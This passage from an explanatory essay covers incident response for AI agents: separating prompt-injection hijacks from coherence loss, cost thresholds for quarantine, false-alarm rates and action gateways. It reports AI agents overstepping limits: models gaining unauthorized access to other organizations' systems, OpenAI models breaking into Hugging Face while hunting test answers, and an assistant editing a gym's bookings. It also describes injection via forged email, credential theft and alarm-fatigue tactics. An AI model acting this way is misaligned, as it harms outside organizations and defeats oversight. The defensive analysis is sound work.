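Suppose the forged email caused the payment, but the company blames a bad summary, restores the approved list and restarts the agent. The email is still in the mailbox, so the agent will read it again. The agent may also have given the attacker its credentials (the keys that let it use other systems), as the agent in Zenity's AgentCore demonstration did. A restart leaves those credentials valid, and it can erase the context, which may be the only full record of what the attacker asked for. The damage continues until somebody notices. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions three incidents in which Anthropic's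 Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. One went undetected for months, though the article doesn't describe any of them as hijacks.

If the summary dropped the list but the company blames an attacker, it shuts down the agent, replaces its credentials and has staff search months of email. It may also accuse a supplier that did nothing wrong. The program that writes the summaries still drops the list, so the agent can make the same payment when the company restarts it.

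Security measures such as new passwords also can't repair what an agent did on its own. In August 2026 an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to get its user into classes. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change.

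The table shows both mistakes and what happens when both causes are present but the company finds only one. C₁ and C₂ are the extra costs compared with the right response.

| Company's diagnosis | Attacker only | Coherence loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Correct | C₁: needless shutdown, new credentials and investigation, with the defect still in place | The company removes this email, but the next one reaches an agent without the list |
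| Coherence loss | C₂: the email and any stolen credentials still work, and evidence may be gone | Correct | The agent gets its list back, but the attacker keeps any stolen credentials |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical failure with two causes. A flaw in how several agents share work makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources and some agents make up results. In that state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Removing the tool would not fix the flaw that led the agent to choose it.

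It is therefore better to ask two questions, whether an attacker was involved and whether something else is broken, than to choose one cause.

### A threshold for treating an agent as hijacked

Let p be the probability that an attacker contributed to the failure. If the company treats the agent as hijacked, it wastes C₁ when there was no attacker, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C₁. If it treats the agent as degraded, meaning that it has only lost coherence, the expected loss is pC₂. Treating the agent as hijacked is cheaper when

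pC₂ > (1 − p)C₁

which rearranges to

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

For example, if a needless shutdown and investigation cost $2,000 and a missed hijack costs $100,000, the threshold is 2,000/102,000, or about 2%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if they are equal and about 17% if a missed hijack costs five times as much.

The company may therefore have to respond to a cause that isn't the most likely one. After three tests on the invoice agent, the investigator put the probability of a hijack at 32% and of a corrupted tool output at 36%. Given these costs, the company should quarantine the email and revoke the agent's credentials while it checks the database.

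The dollar amounts are invented. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no figures for either mistake, so each company has to estimate its own costs. The ratio between the two costs will vary by agent. If an agent only drafts emails for a person to send, missing a hijack may cost little more than a needless shutdown.

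### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company has 1,010 failed runs. The agent lost coherence in 1,000 of them, and an attacker hijacked it in the other 10. A classifier catches 90% of the hijacks and wrongly flags 5% of the incoherent runs, so it flags 9 hijacks and 50 incoherent runs. About 15% of the flagged runs (9 of 59) are hijacks.

If C₂ is 50 times C₁, the threshold is about 2%. The company should quarantine every flagged run, which means isolating the agent and responding as if an attacker were involved, although most of the alarms are wrong. The 951 runs that the classifier didn't flag include only one hijack, which puts them far below the threshold. This table compares three policies, with costs in multiples of C₁:

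| Policy | Hijacks missed | Degraded runs quarantined | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine nothing | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Quarantine flagged runs | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Quarantine every run | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The Australian Signals Directorate guide warns that degraded performance could indicate compromise. That is a good reason to run the classifier, but it wouldn't justify a quarantine by itself in this example, because only 1% of the failed runs are hijacks.

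Different numbers can reverse the conclusion. Quarantining the 59 flagged runs wastes 50C₁ and avoids 9C₂, so it is a net loss if C₂ is less than about 5.6C₁. If C₂ stays at 50C₁, quarantining is also a net loss when there is fewer than one hijack per 900 degraded runs, or when the classifier flags more than 45% of degraded runs.

At least one hijack test raises that many false alarms. The rule that Ahad and colleagues rebuilt from CausalArmor flagged 69% of ordinary privileged decisions, while MELON flagged 9% of ordinary tasks. If a classifier flagged 69% of the degraded runs, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be hijacks, and the company would do better to ignore the classifier. Both rates were measured on agents working normally, and the rate for degraded agents could be higher, since AttriGuard seems to have blocked legitimate calls by an erratic Llama model.

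A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading if it is measured per step. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in 1,000 has a 13% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a 140-step run, assuming its mistakes are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 2,700.

### Alarms that people ignore

Detecting intrusions into computer networks poses the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical site whose computers produce 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events raises about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a detector by its accuracy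 without considering how rare intrusions are.

By the cost rule, an alarm that is right 2% of the time is still just about worth acting on when C₂ is 50 times C₁. But Axelsson expected that when so few alarms are real, staff would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if they had time to investigate each one. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of plant operators, which seemed to show that most people stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms are false.

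Ignoring alarms can cancel much of a classifier's benefit. Suppose the staff in the 1,010-run example ignore half of the alarms at random. They avoid 25 needless quarantines but miss an average of 4.5 more hijacks, and the total cost rises from 100C₁ to 300C₁.

Attackers can exploit false alarms too. Axelsson cites old security advice that a burglar should break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could send an agent many harmless emails worded like injections, then send a real injection once staff had stopped checking the alarms.

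A person doesn't have to respond to every alarm, though. A program can pause an agent or hold a payment when the probability of a hijack passes a low threshold, and call someone only when it passes a higher one.

### Comparing the responses

Each response has its own threshold, the probability of an attack above which it is worth using, because each has a different cost and prevents a different loss. Suppose a short pause costs $5 in delayed work if there is no attacker and prevents a $5,000 loss if there is one. Its threshold is about 0.1%. Suppose revoking a set of credentials costs $2,000 if there is no attacker, because a dozen other programs use them, and prevents a further $20,000 loss if there is one. Its threshold is about 9%. If the probability of an attack is 1%, the company should pause the agent but leave the credentials alone, and at 15% it should do both.

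| Response | If the agent was hijacked | If the agent lost coherence | Cost when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Stops its actions, but not an attacker who has its credentials | Stops further mistakes | Delayed work |
| Block irreversible actions | Prevents payments and messages, but the agent can still read data | Prevents the same actions | Legitimate payments have to wait |
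| Save the state | Keeps the attacker's text and what the agent did with it | Keeps the context from before and after compaction | Storage, and another copy of private data |
| Revoke credentials | Shuts out an attacker who is using them | Doesn't fix the cause | Other programs may stop working |
| Refresh the context | Fails if the agent reads the same email again | Helps if the lost instruction comes back | Lost progress, and lost evidence if nobody saved it |
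| Restart the agent | Meets the same email and may repeat the payment | May clear a random error but not a lasting defect | Lost progress and repeated actions |

The first three responses help under either diagnosis, so a company can use them before it knows the cause. Revoking credentials helps only if someone might have stolen them. Refreshing the context and restarting the agent are risky first steps because they discard evidence and put the agent back to work.

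The company should revoke the old credentials at once, but clean the agent's memory and mailbox before issuing new ones. If the attacker's instructions are still in the agent's memory, it may hand over the new credentials too.

The state is worth saving even though the company plans to rerun the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends keeping the model's original outputs as well as the prompts, since a rerun may produce different outputs. The framework also warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence. A language model that reads the saved log will also read the forged email, so it should have no access to payments or other sensitive tools.

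### Containing first and diagnosing later

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a company can contain an agent without knowing where it came from. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to July 11. Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later, disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, still without knowing its source. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had broken in while it was testing them.

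The first public explanation was more incomplete than wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had correctly blamed an autonomous AI agent system but didn't know which model it ran on. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and had neither lost coherence nor fallen for a planted email. If Hugging Face had waited to learn this before shutting them out, they would have had eight more days inside its systems. Shutting them out was right whoever had sent them.

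OpenAI's technical report on the incident also lists an outage in early July, which agents caused by compromising Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. An outage can easily look like an operational fault, so a company should save the state even when nobody suspects an agent.

Official guidance mostly supports containing the agent before diagnosing the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that rules automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Neither measure requires a diagnosis. Their advice to return an agent to a known-good version is less reliable. It may fix a bad update, but the older version could be hijacked by the same forged email.

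To preserve evidence, the guide also recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent that had lost track of its task could also delete logs, for example while freeing up disk space.

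The Coalition for Secure AI framework advises making forensic copies before containment. If an agent can make another payment in seconds, pausing it first and then copying everything is safer, provided the pause leaves its context intact. Killing the agent's process, as Summer Yue did to save her inbox, is faster but may lose information that existed only in the running program. For agents with memory, the framework also advises resetting the memory and purging conversation history. Doing either before making the copies would destroy evidence.

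The framework gives little guidance for incidents without an attacker. One of its sample playbooks (step-by-step response plans) starts by checking for prompt injection and ends there if there is none. An agent that has lost its approved list would pass this check and go back to work with the same defect. If the injection came from a retrieved document, the playbook's steps are to filter the document, alert the security team and log the incident. It has no step for revoking credentials, although the framework elsewhere recommends replacing keys.

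A better plan would send the incident to someone whichever diagnosis is reached. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre in effect recommends this when it says, in advice republished by New Business, that response plans should cover failures, misuse and loss of control. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells cyber-risk products, similarly says that containing an agent takes minutes, that working out what kind of incident it is takes longer, and that there is often no attacker.

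### Blocking actions whatever their cause

Errico's AARM specification applies this principle through a gateway that checks each tool call before it runs. A rule against emailing customer data to outsiders applies regardless of why the agent tried to send it. For the invoice agent, a rule would compare each account with a copy of the approved list that the agent can't change. It would stop the payment to an unlisted account whether the cause was a forged email, a bad summary or a corrupted record.

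The gateway can allow an action, deny it, modify it, ask a person to approve it, or defer it until more information is available. Some actions, such as deleting a company's main database, are always forbidden, whatever explanation the agent gives. For others, the decision depends on what has happened in the session. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send emails, but the gateway can stop it from emailing an outsider just after reading those records. It can also permit a deletion that it would normally refuse if the user asked the agent to clear out old test data.

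Deferring an action is suitable when the cause is unclear. Errico's example is an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, which could be an attack, a mistake or a sensible response to a security problem. The gateway holds the action and keeps its place in the sequence so the agent's later actions don't run out of order.

AARM can also help with the diagnosis afterwards. The gateway keeps a receipt for each action, which records what the agent tried to do, the context, the decision and the result. It also records which person, service account and agent session were behind the action. If someone uses stolen credentials to make a payment from outside, the missing agent session would be a clue, unless the attacker can fake one. Errico recommends keeping the session's history as a chain of entries, each with a code calculated from the previous one, so that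 changing an old entry leaves a trace.

Blocking an action doesn't repair the agent. A hijacked agent may look for another way to do what the attacker wants, and a degraded one may keep retrying the same payment. After several blocked attempts, the company should pause the agent and investigate.

The gateway also catches only what its rules cover, so it would let a hijacked agent overpay an approved supplier unless another rule checked the amount. AARM's measure of how far an action has strayed from the request might catch some actions that the rules miss, but it can also raise false alarms. Errico set out to define what such a system must do rather than build one, so the false-alarm rate will depend on each company's version.

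Asking a person to approve uncertain actions has limits too. Errico cites research showing that attackers can forge approval prompts, so the person sees one action and the agent carries out another. Agents can also make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. A company should require approval only for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate guide adds that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that has gone wrong can't be trusted to make that choice.

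### When stopping does harm

Pausing the invoice agent for an hour probably costs little, since most bills can wait, but other agents do urgent work. Suppose an agent orders medicine for a hospital. Stopping it for a day would force the hospital to spend $30,000 on emergency supplies, and a hijack would cost $100,000 if nobody stopped the agent.

Stopping the agent costs the hospital $30,000 whether or not there is an attacker, so C₁ is $30,000. C₂ is only $70,000, because stopping a hijacked agent saves $100,000 but still costs $30,000. The threshold is therefore 30%, and an alarm that is right 15% of the time wouldn't justify stopping this agent, though it would justify quarantining the invoice agent.

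The hospital can instead restrict the agent, for example by letting it place normal orders with known suppliers and having staff approve anything else. If the extra staff time costs $1,000 and the restriction prevents $80,000 of the damage from a hijack, it is worthwhile when the probability of a hijack is above about 1.3%. The Australian Signals Directorate guide calls this graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. An attacker could still make the agent place harmful orders that look normal.

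Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause damage. A sudden pause could leave money withdrawn from one account but not yet paid into another, or a server offline in the middle of an update. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing safe stopping points in advance and letting the agent reach the next one, unless the action in progress is itself suspicious.

An automatic response can also make things worse. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then add to the damage with further actions based on it. A company that uses a second agent to respond to incidents should limit how many times that agent can restart a service or replace credentials before a person takes over.

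Attackers may also want the agent to stop. If one suspicious sentence is enough to shut down the hospital's ordering, anyone who can email the hospital can interrupt its supplies without hijacking the agent. For such an agent, it is safer to quarantine the email, hold any order that depends on it, and continue the agent's other work.
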